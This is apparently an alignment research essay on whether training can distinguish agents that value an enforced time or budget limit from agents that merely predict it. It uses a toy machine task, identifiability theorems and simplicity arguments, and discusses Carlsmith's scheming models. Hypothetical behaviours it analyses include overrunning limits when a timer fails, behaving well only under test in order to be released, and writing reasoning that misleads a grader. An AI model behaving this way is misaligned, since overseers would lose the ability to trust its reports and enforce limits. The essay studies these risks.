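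Training penalizes caring about later units, not failing to value the limit. Suppose the stop-valuing and compliance-valuing agents also care about units that others make. They would still stop after step 5, but they would upgrade four times first, because their goals object only to their own late steps. Training pushes them away from this plan just as it does the limit-predicting agent. The time-bounded agent doesn't care what the successor makes, so it keeps its 9, as does the habit-driven agent. Adding a successor therefore separates goals that extend past step 5 from goals that don't. The three agents whose goals extend past step 5 remain tied, although two of them would stop if the timer failed and the other wouldn't.

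*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, which would require goals that extend beyond the training episode. One example is a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem and wants the problem solved, no matter when. It might calculate that the best use of its time is to write a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Training would penalise the letter, because the problem would still be unsolved after five minutes. But if the model's best plan is simply to solve the problem, training would not penalise its open-ended goal.

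Carlsmith calls the relevant period the *incentivized episode*. It is roughly the period after an action over which training directly punishes a model for not pursuing good results. Later events don't affect the updates. If training lasts six months, the episode can't be longer than that and may be much shorter. A model that learns to collect gold coins in a ten-minute window could come to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward.

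The incentivized episode can continue after the agent stops acting. Suppose the developer waits for the successor to finish and counts its units too. Four upgrades now earn 25 and two earn 21, so agents that care about later units do better in training than the time-bounded agent. A real developer would create the same incentive by waiting a week to see whether an agent's code causes errors in use. The incentivized episode also doesn't always match what developers call an episode, particularly when one episode can affect the next.

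Predictions of later results can have this effect even if nobody waits for the results. Carlsmith describes a supervisor who rewards a model immediately for actions that seem likely to raise a company's long-term profit. Pardo and colleagues do something similar when they add estimates of future reward at some cut-offs. If the training algorithm credited the agent with four more steps of production at the machine's final rate, the totals in the table would become the scores. All five original agents would upgrade twice and score 21, so they would still tie, but they would lose to an agent that planned as if it had nine steps.

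A developer can introduce such credit by accident. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid with two goal squares, where the agent lost a point for every move and episodes ended after three steps. The agent couldn't observe the time remaining, and its learning algorithm updated its estimates of future reward partly from other estimates. It learned to head for the nearest goal even when it had no time to arrive, because estimates from episodes with enough time had spread to identical-looking squares where time was short. REINFORCE avoids this problem by using the complete return of each episode, though it still can't learn the best policy in many tasks if the agent can't observe the time remaining.

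Developers can also use effects beyond the episode deliberately. Carlsmith suggests offering a model chances to sacrifice coins now for more coins later, and training it against accepting them. This could remove a wish for coins over all time before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand this might turn the offer down to protect its goal from change. It would then score the same as a model that doesn't care about later coins.

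An agent that can affect nothing after the cut-off never has to choose between results before it and results after it. If the software wipes the machine after step 5, an agent that wants units at any time makes the same plan as one that wants them by step 5, and neither is penalized. Training therefore favors neither goal when the environment is sealed and resets completely after every episode.

### Unequal planning

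Agents with different goals may not plan equally well, especially if planning uses up the budget. Carlsmith makes this point about scheming models, which have to work out why good performance now would serve a distant goal and watch for chances to escape. The extra reasoning might lower their scores, and developers could strengthen this effect by putting models under more time pressure.

A limit-predicting agent has much less to work out. It needs a prediction of when the run will end, but the time-bounded agent needs the same number for its own calculation, and both then compare the same numbers of upgrades. If planning took a whole step, either agent would have four steps left and make at most 6 units. The habit-driven agent would make 9, so time pressure separates it from the four agents that plan. Any difference among those four is probably small in a task this simple.

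Mistaken predictions matter more. Early in training, an agent that wants units at any time may not yet know about the cut-off. If it expects nine steps, it upgrades four times and earns 5. An update can improve the score by correcting the prediction or by making the agent care only about the first five steps. Both changes recover the missing 4 units, so training rewards the agent equally whether the right number is in its predictions or its values.

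Valuing a limit can reduce an agent's reward. Suppose the stop-valuing agent has lost count and doesn't fully trust the timer. It is about to produce 3 more units, but with probability *q* it has already passed step 5, in which case producing would incur a penalty of 10. It stops if 10*q* is greater than 3, so if *q* is above 30%. If it is actually at step 5, it loses 3 units of reward by stopping, while the limit-predicting agent has no reason to hesitate and produces. Training will correct the hesitation, perhaps by improving the agent's count or its trust in the timer, but perhaps also by weakening its dislike of overruns. A stop-valuing agent that counts perfectly earns the same reward as the limit-predicting agent.

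Lamb and colleagues suspect a similar hesitation in agents they trained with Gate-Neg, the rule that gives −1 for going over budget. These agents generally complied best when nothing cut them off, but their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's across the experiments, compared with 3.3 for Gate. They could cross their limits in training, unlike the machine's five agents, so the comparison illustrates how caution can reduce success but doesn't show how large the reduction would be under an always-enforced limit.

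Varying the limit lets training distinguish more of the agents. Suppose the operator announces a limit of 3, 5 or 7 steps at the start of each episode, and the timer always enforces it. With 3 steps, the habit-driven agent upgrades twice and produces once, making 3 units when 4 are possible. With 7 steps, the best plan makes 16 units. The stop-valuing agent stops at step 5 with 9 units, and the time-bounded agent makes at most 15 because it upgrades only twice. Training therefore favours the compliance-valuing and limit-predicting agents, which both adapt to every announcement.

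But these two stay tied, and so does a variant of the time-bounded agent that cares only about units made before whatever deadline the operator announces. Lamb and colleagues drew each episode's budget at random from a fixed set, which is a good way to teach an agent to adapt to its budget but wouldn't break the tie under Trunc.

### Training by other means

A grader who reads the agent's written reasoning can reward more than the units it makes. If the limit-predicting agent writes that it would continue if the timer allowed, the grader can give it a lower score. The training signal still comes from reward, but the reasoning is now part of the behaviour being rewarded. Agents that reveal different attitudes to the limit therefore no longer behave alike, and training can separate them.

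A grader that scores written reasoning gives the same score to agents that write the same thing. "Five steps remain, so two upgrades are best" is equally good reasoning for all four agents that plan. A limit-predicting agent might also learn to leave out remarks that the grader dislikes, or to give reasons that don't guide its actions. So how much the grader adds depends on whether the writing reflects the computation that chooses the action.

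Training on written principles doesn't need a reward. A developer can train a language model to predict documents saying that an agent should stop when its budget is spent, even if nothing stops it. The update makes that text more probable, and it may also change what the agent does at step 6, because the same network chooses the agent's actions. A principle of stopping at whatever limit the operator has set favours the compliance-valuing agent over the stop-valuing one, whose limit is fixed, and over the limit-predicting one.

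How much the text affects an agent's actions is an empirical question. An agent may state the principle perfectly and still not follow it, and the documents alone don't distinguish it from an agent that does. Examples in which an agent reaches its limit, remains free to act and stops would be a more direct signal, because training the model to imitate them adds a term for stopping to the update. They still wouldn't show whether the agent values compliance or has a habit of stopping when it sees that its budget is spent.

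The fourth premise is never strictly true for a language model, because the model has already learned from a lot of text before reinforcement learning begins. In the experiment with year labels, imitation training gave one policy an initial lead over another that later earned the same reward. Earlier training could favor any of the five agents in the same way.

### The behavioral selection model

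Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mixture as a special case of the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris introduced in 2025. The model represents an AI system's behaviour as the product of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions in some or all situations. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. To forecast which patterns will shape behaviour after training, we ask what each would make the system do during training, and how far those actions would cause the pattern to keep or gain influence. In reinforcement learning, actions do this mainly by earning reward.

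On this model, selection equally favours motivations that earn equal reward, so other influences must determine which one the system ends up with. These influences, called priors, include behaviour learned in earlier training and any tendency of the learning process to prefer simple or fast computations. The name comes from an analogy with Bayesian reasoning, in which the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under each hypothesis. The limit-predicting and compliance-valuing agents would behave the same way in training, so this ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same.

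Training may not preserve those odds. In the mixture for the machine, a two-to-one lead grew even though both agents earned 9, because the update rule gave more credit to the agent that acted more often. A forecast needs to account for both which agent started ahead and how the learning algorithm treats agents that earn the same.

Selection can also happen outside the training reward, because developers usually test a model before releasing it and may retrain or abandon it if they dislike the results. A test in which the timer fails could distinguish a compliance-valuing agent from a limit-predicting one, even if no training episode had. But if the limit-predicting agent recognised the test and wanted to be released, it might stop on time for that reason, and the test would not distinguish them.

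## What the identifiability theorems prove

In the machine task, simple arithmetic shows that reward can't distinguish between several agents with different goals. Researchers have proved more general results about *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to answer a question, such as what an agent wants. Most of the theorems concern an outside observer or an algorithm that infers goals from data, so applying them to a network in training requires an extra assumption.

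### Impatience or a risk of ending

Reinforcement learning often uses a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step the agent waits. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take 1 unit of reward now or 2 units in ten steps. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent takes 1 unit now.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes 1 unit now over 2 units ten steps later, and it could do so for either of two reasons. An impatient agent is sure the 2 units will arrive, but cares 10% less about a payment for each step of delay. A patient agent doesn't mind waiting, but believes each step carries a 10% risk of the run ending, which leaves it a 35% chance of collecting. Both multiply every payment by the same power of 0.9, so they make the same choices between payments at different times. If the risk disappears and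 both agents know it, the patient agent values the later payment at 2 and waits, while the impatient agent still takes 1 unit now.

These agents differ in what they believe as well as in what they want. If the impatient agent also believed in the 10% risk, it would multiply a reward's value by 0.81 for each step of delay. It would then value 2 units in five steps at 0.70 and refuse to wait, while the patient agent would value them at 1.18 and wait. So an observer who knew what an agent believed about the risk could work out how impatient it was.

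An observer who knows for certain that an agent expects a hard deadline still can't tell from its plans how it values units after the deadline. When an agent plans, a unit at step *t* counts for *w*ₜ × *p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ is how much the agent would value that unit and *p*ₜ is the probability that it gets to make it. In the five-step task, *p*ₜ is 1 up to step 5 and 0 afterwards, so the product after step 5 is 0 for any value of *w*ₜ.

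### Reward functions that fit the same data

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) analyse algorithms that infer a reward function from data, such as an expert's behaviour. A reward function here gives a number to every *transition*, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function would not affect the data. No amount of such data can distinguish the original function from the changed one.

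Three kinds of change matter for limits:

- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives each state any number we like. It works like a loan. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a certain room and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 9 on entering the room and loses 10 on leaving it. If it leaves one step after entering, the loss is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel.
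- *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. An agent that maximises average reward treats a certain 3 and a coin toss for 0 or 6 as equally good.
- A *mask* changes the reward in any way at all, but only on a chosen set of transitions.

Theorem 3.4 concerns an observer who watches a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses every action sometimes and better actions more often. After two upgrades at the machine, for example, producing leads to 9 units and a third upgrade to at most 8, so with the noise parameter set to 1, the agent would produce about 73% of the time. Unlimited observation reveals these probabilities in every state the agent can reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that the probabilities determine the reward function up to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a mask of unreachable transitions, which no run from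 a permitted starting state could contain.

In Theorem 3.7, the learner has much more information, because it knows the exact return of every run that could occur. This rules out S′-redistribution on reachable transitions and allows potential shaping only if Φ is 0 in every starting state. The mask of unreachable transitions remains, because the returns contain no information about the reward for a transition that appears in no possible run.

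The theorems assume runs that never end and a discount factor below 1, but the machine task can be made to fit. Let the state include the step number and the stated limit, and let the timer move the agent after step 5 to a final state where it earns nothing. A discount factor of 0.99 leaves the best plan unchanged. Leaving discounting aside, the four agents that have utility functions assign these rewards to producing at rate 3:

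| Agent | Steps 3 to 5, limit 5 | Step 6, limit 5, timer failed | Step 6, limit extended to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-valuing | 3 | −7 | −7 |
| Time-bounded | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance-valuing | 3 | −7 | 3 |
| Limit-predicting | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No training run reaches a state in the last two columns, so the four reward functions differ only by a mask of unreachable transitions. Both theorems then imply that the data fit all four equally well, however many episodes are run with a working timer.

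It matters that the agent *couldn't* reach these states, because an observer can learn something from states that an agent could have reached but didn't. A perfectly optimal agent never upgrades a third time, so nobody sees what it does at rate 4. But if units made at rate 4 were worth far more to it than other units, it would have upgraded again. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.6 that the reward can vary greatly, but not arbitrarily, in states that an optimal agent could visit but doesn't. No such limit applies to the reward at step 6, because the agent never had the option of going there.

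This ambiguity is harmless while the timer works. Skalse and colleagues show that for many kinds of data, including scored runs and the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent, any reward function that fits the data is enough to find the best policy for the environment the data came from.

They also suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. In the machine task, enforced limits of 3, 5 and 7 steps would let the agent reach step 6 when the announced limit is 7, so the data would show how the agent values step 6 under that limit. But there would still be no run that reaches step 6 under a limit of 5.

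### When the environment changes

Lifting a limit creates a transfer problem, because the data come from one environment and the agent then acts in another. Skalse and colleagues remark that no guarantee is possible if the two environments have very different reachable states. What an algorithm has learnt about the reward will then depend mostly on its inductive bias. This follows directly from the mask, and it applies well to an always-enforced limit because every state after the cut-off is new.

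Theorem 4.2 shows that much smaller changes can cause a similar problem. In training, producing at step 5 leads to the end of the run, but with a broken timer it leads to step 6. If the reward can depend on which state comes next, a reward function that gives 3 for producing and then ending could give any number for producing and then continuing. More generally, the theorem shows that for any values assigned to the actions whose consequences differ between the two environments, some reward function produces those values in the new environment and differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the old.

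This can happen even if the timer sometimes fails in training, say in a random 1% of episodes. One agent might lose 1 whenever the run ends at step 5 and gain 99 whenever it continues. Another might have the same amounts with the signs reversed. Both adjustments average zero, and neither agent can influence the timer, so they behave identically up to step 5. An observer would sometimes see what they do at step 6, but still wouldn't know that the first would give up a lot of reward to disable the timer and the second would give up a lot to keep it. Seeing the exact return each agent assigns to each run would reveal the difference.

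Skalse and colleagues point out that Theorem 4.2 depends on letting reward vary with the successor state. If reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution can't change anything and the theorem no longer applies. The argument about limits doesn't depend on the theorem, because all the rewards in the table depend only on the state and action, and they still differ after step 5.

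In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a counterpart for discount factors, which complicates the choice between 1 unit now and 2 units later. An observer who knows that the agent discounts only because of the risk of ending might still not know what the agent will do when that risk falls. Suppose a room gives a reward of 9 on entry and −10 on leaving one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, a visit is worth nothing, so the observer can't tell from behaviour whether the agent's reward function includes these two rewards. At 0.99, the visit is worth −0.9, or −900 if both rewards are a thousand times larger, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

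According to Skalse and Abate's theorem, any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause this problem if the agent's actions affect where it goes. This is a worst-case result. It shows that a reward function with an enormous hidden loan would fit the data, but gives no reason to think that real agents have one.

### When the goal is known but the world model isn't

So far, the observer has known how the environment works but not what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues study the reverse. They assume that the observer knows the utility the agent maximises, and that the agent's world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in training, a condition they call *grounding*. The observer doesn't know what the model predicts outside training. This is why nobody could foresee which of two treatments their medical AI would choose for patients taking a second drug.

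Their Theorem 1 determines when an observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes a variable at a new value. Put utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare two decisions, *d* and *d*\*. If the agent's world model must give *d* the higher expected utility, whichever of the compatible models it has, the agent won't choose *d*\*. So the observer needs the smallest possible lead of *d* over *d*\*. In the simplest version, where the agent sees nothing else relevant before deciding, this is

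*pu* − (*pu*\* + 1 − *p*).

Here *p* is the fraction of training cases in which the variable already had the new value, and *u* and *u*\* are the average utilities of *d* and *d*\* in those cases. We assume *p* is the same for both decisions. The data don't cover the remaining cases, so for those the formula uses the lowest possible utility, 0, for *d* and the highest, 1, for *d*\*.

In the medical example, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment B worked for all of them, while treatment A worked for half. The smallest possible lead of B over A is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and that of A over B is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, although the data narrow the range.

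Now let the new value be "the limit is lifted". Under an always-enforced limit *p* is 0, and the formula becomes

0 − (0 + 1) = −1.

This is the lowest value the scale allows, and it is the same for every pair of decisions, so no decision can be ruled out. Bellot and colleagues assume that every value has positive probability in training, so a probability of zero is the limiting case of their theorem. The result approaches −1 smoothly as *p* shrinks.

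A few exceptions wouldn't be enough under these assumptions. Even if *d* always had utility 1 and *d*\* always 0 when the limit happened to be lifted, the smallest lead would be 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The requirement is so demanding because the theorem allows for hidden causes. For example, the timer might fail mainly on easy tasks, and those episodes would reveal little about lifting the limit on a hard one. A tester can remove this problem by lifting the limit at random. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives tighter bounds when the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has deliberately set some of the variables.

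What the agent knows about the change also matters. If it learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, then by Theorem 3 the smallest lead is −1 regardless of the training data. A warning that "the timer may behave differently today" would tell an observer only that much.

For limits, the unknown world model is a second source of uncertainty. Suppose an observer knows that an agent wants as many units as possible, with no limit in its goal. The timer fails and the agent knows this, but it still upgrades twice, produces three times and stops. It might believe that the machine jams after step 5, or that someone throws away units made after that. Training never contradicted either belief. So stopping when the timer fails doesn't prove that an agent values the limit, unless the observer also knows what the agent expected to happen if it continued.

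In practice, an observer may know neither the goal nor the world model. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that has come to pursue its own idea of health rather than the measured outcome. If the AI's idea and the measurement agree at least 90% of the time when the measurement shows a healthy patient, their lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about how the two are related, the bounds fall to −1. Agreement during training doesn't help when a limit is lifted, because it covers only cases that training includes.

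Choosing the simplest overall explanation of an agent's behaviour may not reveal what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate discuss a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about inferring both an agent's reward function and how it turns reward into behaviour from the same data. If the learning algorithm favours jointly simple explanations, some solutions will always fit the behaviour but give the wrong reward function. Bellot and colleagues mention asking the AI what it would do, but they exclude its answers from their analysis because it might not do what it says.

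### What it takes to call something a constraint

Some algorithms infer limits from behaviour, which seems to be what an observer needs. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a simple reward, such as one for taking a short route, and a model of the environment without the constraints. They assume that a demonstrator takes each possible route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The algorithm then looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. In effect, it forbids high-reward routes that the demonstrator would be expected to take but never did.

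Suppose we run this algorithm on a nine-step machine that has no timer, and the reward is the number of units made. The demonstrator upgrades twice, produces three times and stops after step 5 with 9 units. Under the model, a run that makes 25 units should be e¹⁶ (nearly nine million) times as likely as this one. A constraint against acting after step 5 rules out every run with more units, which makes the demonstrator's run the most likely, so the algorithm would return a constraint.

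It would do so only because of the environment model and reward we supplied. If the model had already included the timer, the demonstration would have been the best possible run and needed no explanation. If the reward had counted only units made by step 5, the missing upgrades wouldn't have been surprising, though we might still have wondered why the demonstrator always stopped. The method holds the goal fixed and compares sets of constraints, so it never checks whether a different goal would explain the demonstration instead.

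Scobee and Sastry's experiment with human walkers shows how an observer might justify the goal. They first learnt a reward from recordings of people crossing an empty floor. From recordings of 16 volunteers with an obstacle in the way, the algorithm then correctly inferred that something blocked the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. It needed the empty-floor recordings to do this. The equivalent for an agent with a deadline would be recordings without the deadline, which can't be made if the deadline is always enforced.

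Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for behaviour that is either prohibited or infeasible. In their example of a car, a speed limit prohibits going above 100 km/h, while the engine makes it infeasible to accelerate at more than 4 m/s². The algorithm treats both the same way, so even if it correctly found a constraint at step 5, we wouldn't know whether the agent respected a rule or couldn't continue.

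*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to extend the method to larger problems, and includes physical laws among the possible constraints. In its example, an expert takes a longer route because a lion occupies the lower bridge. The lion is missing from the simulator, so a learner that considers only distance would take the lower bridge and be eaten. After watching the expert, the learner avoids that bridge without knowing why, which keeps it safe while the lion is there. If the lion leaves, the expert will start to use the lower bridge unless the expert dislikes the bridge itself.

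The algorithms also need other assumptions. Scobee and Sastry require that no demonstration ever violate the constraint. They also have to restrict the candidate constraints, since otherwise the best explanation is that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours as few constraints as possible. These assumptions are sensible for teaching a robot, but the researchers chose them rather than inferring them from the demonstrations.

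### From observers to trained networks

These theorems and methods all concern a person or algorithm inferring a goal from data, which a network in training doesn't do. To apply the theorems to a network, we have to assume that training gives it a goal much as a reward-learning algorithm arrives at a reward function. Skalse and colleagues model such an algorithm as converging to some reward function compatible with the data. The corresponding assumption is that the network ends up pursuing some goal that fits its training, and that nothing else restricts which goal it is.

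If that is right, Theorem 3.7 applies. Real training gives the learner less information than the theorem assumes, because it samples a limited number of runs rather than providing the exact return of every possible one. The network's goal could then assign any value to acting after the cut-off.

The assumption could fail because the network has no goal, as with the habit-driven agent, which has no reward function for the theorem to describe. A weaker form of the conclusion still holds for this agent, because the policy gradient contains no term for an action at step 6.

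A network might also have a goal that doesn't fit the returns. It only has to choose the right actions to earn 9 units at the machine, so it could care about having the machine at rate 3 by the third step and then keeping it busy. This goal leads to the best run but would rank some of the worse runs differently from the developer's reward. Training that stops early could leave a stranger goal in place. In these cases the network's goal can vary more than Theorem 3.7 allows, so the mismatch with the returns doesn't help show that reward determines the goal.

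The claim that only fit restricts the goal is more doubtful. The theorems treat the reward for each transition as a separate number, which can change without affecting the others. But a network may apply what it learns about step 5 to step 6. Suppose it could represent only goals that give every unit the same value, whenever the agent makes it. Training up to step 5 would then also determine the value of a unit made at step 6. If the network could also represent a penalty for late steps, training up to step 5 would no longer determine that value. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the form of the reward function, for example to a weighted sum of a few features, may reduce the ambiguity.

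The theorems prove that the training data don't determine whether an agent values a limit or only models it. They don't prove that the outcome is random or that every compatible goal is equally likely, because inductive bias may favour one goal, as it did in the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Earlier training on text may also favour one, and none of these theorems includes that text in the training data it covers.

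Suppose a developer trains twenty agents from different random starting weights, and all of them turn out to be limit-predicting agents. An observer who saw only episodes with a working timer could never discover this by watching them. But the developer could break the timer for a few agents, make sure they knew it was broken, and see whether they carried on past the limit. If they all did, that would be good evidence about the other agents, because the same training process produced them.

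## Whether simplicity favours a goal without a limit

The goal "make units" is shorter than "make units by step 5", and both earn full reward when the limit is always enforced. If training tends to find the simplest goal that earns full reward, this small difference could lead it to the goal without a limit, producing an agent that keeps making units when its timer fails. Whether that happens depends on what "simple" means for a neural network and how strongly training favours simple goals.

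### Why a goal might have no time limit by default

Carlsmith argues that goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. Making a model indifferent to everything after some horizon takes extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. For example, the model given five minutes for a maths problem could easily want the problem solved without the five minutes becoming part of its goal. Carlsmith compares this to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their influence.

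In the machine task, a unit earns the same reward at steps 3, 4 and 5, and the simplest rule that fits is that a unit is always worth 1. Under the time-bounded agent's goal, a unit's value falls to 0 at step 6. The stop-valuing agent's goal adds a penalty that starts at the same step. Training never reaches step 6, where both goals change.

### The argument in bits

One way to make "simpler is likelier" precise is to write each candidate goal as a string of 0s and 1s, and give a goal of length *L* a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A fair coin produces any particular string of *L* bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ, and each extra bit halves that probability. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

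Suppose the clause "by step 5" takes 10 bits, enough to pick out one number from 1 to 1,024. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of "make units" over "make units by step 5". If the agent already represents the limit, and its goal can refer to that representation with a 3-bit pointer, the odds are only 8 to 1. These lengths are illustrative, not measured from a real network. An agent earns 9 units with either goal, so if training works like Bayesian updating, it doesn't change the odds.

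The ratio of 1,024 to 1 compares the goal with no clause to the goal with one particular clause. A 10-bit clause could name any of 1,024 steps, and the 1,020 horizons from 5 upwards all fit the training equally well, because no run gets past step 5. Together, these horizons are almost as probable as the goal with no clause, so this prior barely favours having no limit over having some limit. But it heavily disfavours a limit of exactly 5. All but four of the 1,020 horizons are at step 9 or later, and an agent with one of those would use the whole of a nine-step run if the timer failed.

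The habit-driven agent is simpler still. Its five moves, with two options each, take 5 bits to specify, while a planner needs a world model and a search procedure as well as a goal. If the task never varies, simplicity therefore favours the habit over a planner with any of the goals. If the task came in 1,000 versions, a list of five moves for each would take 5,000 bits, and a planner of, say, 2,000 bits would be shorter. The length of the planner's goal matters only when the planner is shorter than the list.

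### Simple in which language?

The number of bits depends on the language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses this problem for a theory of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses higher prior probability. Those probabilities depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs whose length we measure.

In a language where every goal is a total over a range of steps, a goal without a limit may be no shorter to state than a goal with one, because "from step 1 to step 5" and "from step 1 onwards" both have to fill in the end of the range. Time limits look like additions in English partly because listeners supply them. For example, someone who asks a colleague to "find the error in this spreadsheet" rarely wants the search to go on for years.

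Neth mentions the common response that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. This can't settle the matter for an always-enforced limit, because more episodes bring no evidence about step 6. If priors based on two languages favour different goals at the start, they can still do so after a million episodes.

Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a rewritten program from the number of parameters a network uses to implement something. A goal that can be stated briefly may still take many parameters to implement. Suppose a network receives the time remaining as an input that affects nearly every action it takes. A goal that ignores the time remaining might then need extra weights to cancel that input's influence, even though the goal takes fewer words to describe.

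Carlsmith also questions why a preference for simplicity would extend to goals. A learning process that favours simple theories tends to predict the world well because many patterns in the world are simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match. A network could still end up with simple goals as a side effect of this preference, much as someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might prefer a tidy moral theory.

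### Goals that end with the task

A goal can be limited without mentioning time. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer to a user is honest. Honesty is a property of the answer, so the model need not care about anything that happens afterwards. The goal can be stated briefly as "answer this question honestly", with no added time limit.

But a goal that ends with the task doesn't necessarily end at the deadline. An agent that wants to solve the present problem has no reason to continue once it has solved it, but it does have a reason if time runs out first and nothing stops it. The goal "make as many units as possible in this run" covers five steps when the timer works and nine when it fails, so an agent with this goal would upgrade four times if it learned of the fault.

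Simplicity might therefore produce goals that are modest in scope but do not prevent overruns. The agent will stop at the limit only if the property it cares about includes the limit, as in "give an answer within the stated budget". That goal concerns only the present answer, but including the limit still makes it longer.

### Steps, tokens and hours

Even an agent that learns a limit may learn it in the wrong unit. Carlsmith separates calendar time from "model time", which might be measured in simulation steps, tokens, or runs of the network. An assistant could learn to finish its tasks within 100 clicks and keystrokes because training always allowed that many. It is unclear how many hours that would be, since training can pause and restart, simulations can run at different speeds, and a user may take a day to reply.

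Suppose an agent trains with a budget of 12,000 tokens on a server that produces 50 tokens per second. Every episode ends after four minutes, so "stop at 12,000 tokens" and "stop at four minutes" fit the training equally well. On a server half as fast, an agent that learned the token limit would run for eight minutes. If the operator had set a four-minute deadline, the agent would miss it while staying within its token limit. It might also wait an hour for a tool to finish and use no tokens.

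Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend past the episode more likely, since an agent has to limit its goal in calendar time to keep it within the episode. An agent with no clock would have difficulty representing such a limit. A token limit might therefore take far fewer bits to specify than a calendar limit. Developers could separate the two by varying the server speed in training, provided the timer always enforced the same kind of limit.

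Carlsmith considers another way a limit could disappear. A model might start with a tangle of local habits and impulses that work well within each episode, then reflect on what it "really wants" and adopt a tidy goal with no time limit. Carlsmith doubts this prediction is reliable, because many people never systematise their goals, and those who do often still choose short-term ones.

### Counting goals

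A related argument is based on how many goals fit the training. In Carlsmith's version, many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, while the other goals that earn high reward are more specific, so training that picked at random would usually produce a schemer. In the version for limits, there are countless ways for a goal to treat results after the cut-off, and only a few amount to stopping or not caring.

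Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one case they describe, a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and the network learns to add even though almost all of those functions get nearly every other sum wrong.

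Belrose and Pope also rule out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions. In an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, a modified training objective rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set. They were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one, but ordinary training didn't produce them.

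Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post of May 2026, uses a classic puzzle to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole circle.

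Goals at the machine have the same problem. Suppose the timer fails until step 9, and a goal can treat a unit made at each of steps 6, 7, 8 and 9 as good, bad or indifferent. This gives 81 goals, all of which fit the training. In 65 of them at least one late unit is good, so counting suggests an 80% chance that the agent has some reason to carry on. If a goal has to treat all late units alike, only three goals are possible and the chance is one in three, but the training data give no reason to prefer either list.

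Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that it counts the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complex ones, so counting those settings would predict that networks generalise. One commenter argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a short description leaves the remaining bits free to take any value. The 1,020 horizons illustrate this, since many individually improbable goals added up to a probable group. Another reader asked what counting adds once each goal is weighted by its simplicity. Counting then sums the weights, but the conclusion depends on their values, which have to come from evidence about how networks learn.

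Carlsmith doesn't rely on a strict count either. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that tells us little about where Bob ate unless we know which food he likes. Carlsmith also points out that training can overcome a huge imbalance in the count. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, and each training step halved the number of candidates, 100 steps could be enough. This reassurance doesn't apply to an always-enforced limit, because the rival goals earn the same reward and extra training needn't eliminate any of them.

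The May 2026 post still allows that a count can provide some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train AI systems. That seems right for limits too. The variety of goals that would continue past step 5 is a reason not to assume that the agent will stop, but it doesn't give a probability.

### Simplicity against speed

Evan Hubinger made a more detailed argument in 2022, which Carlsmith reports. Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal. If the first two are the same for every candidate, only the complexity of the goal differs. Schemers' goals can be very simple, so simplicity favours them, but speed counts against them because scheming takes extra reasoning.

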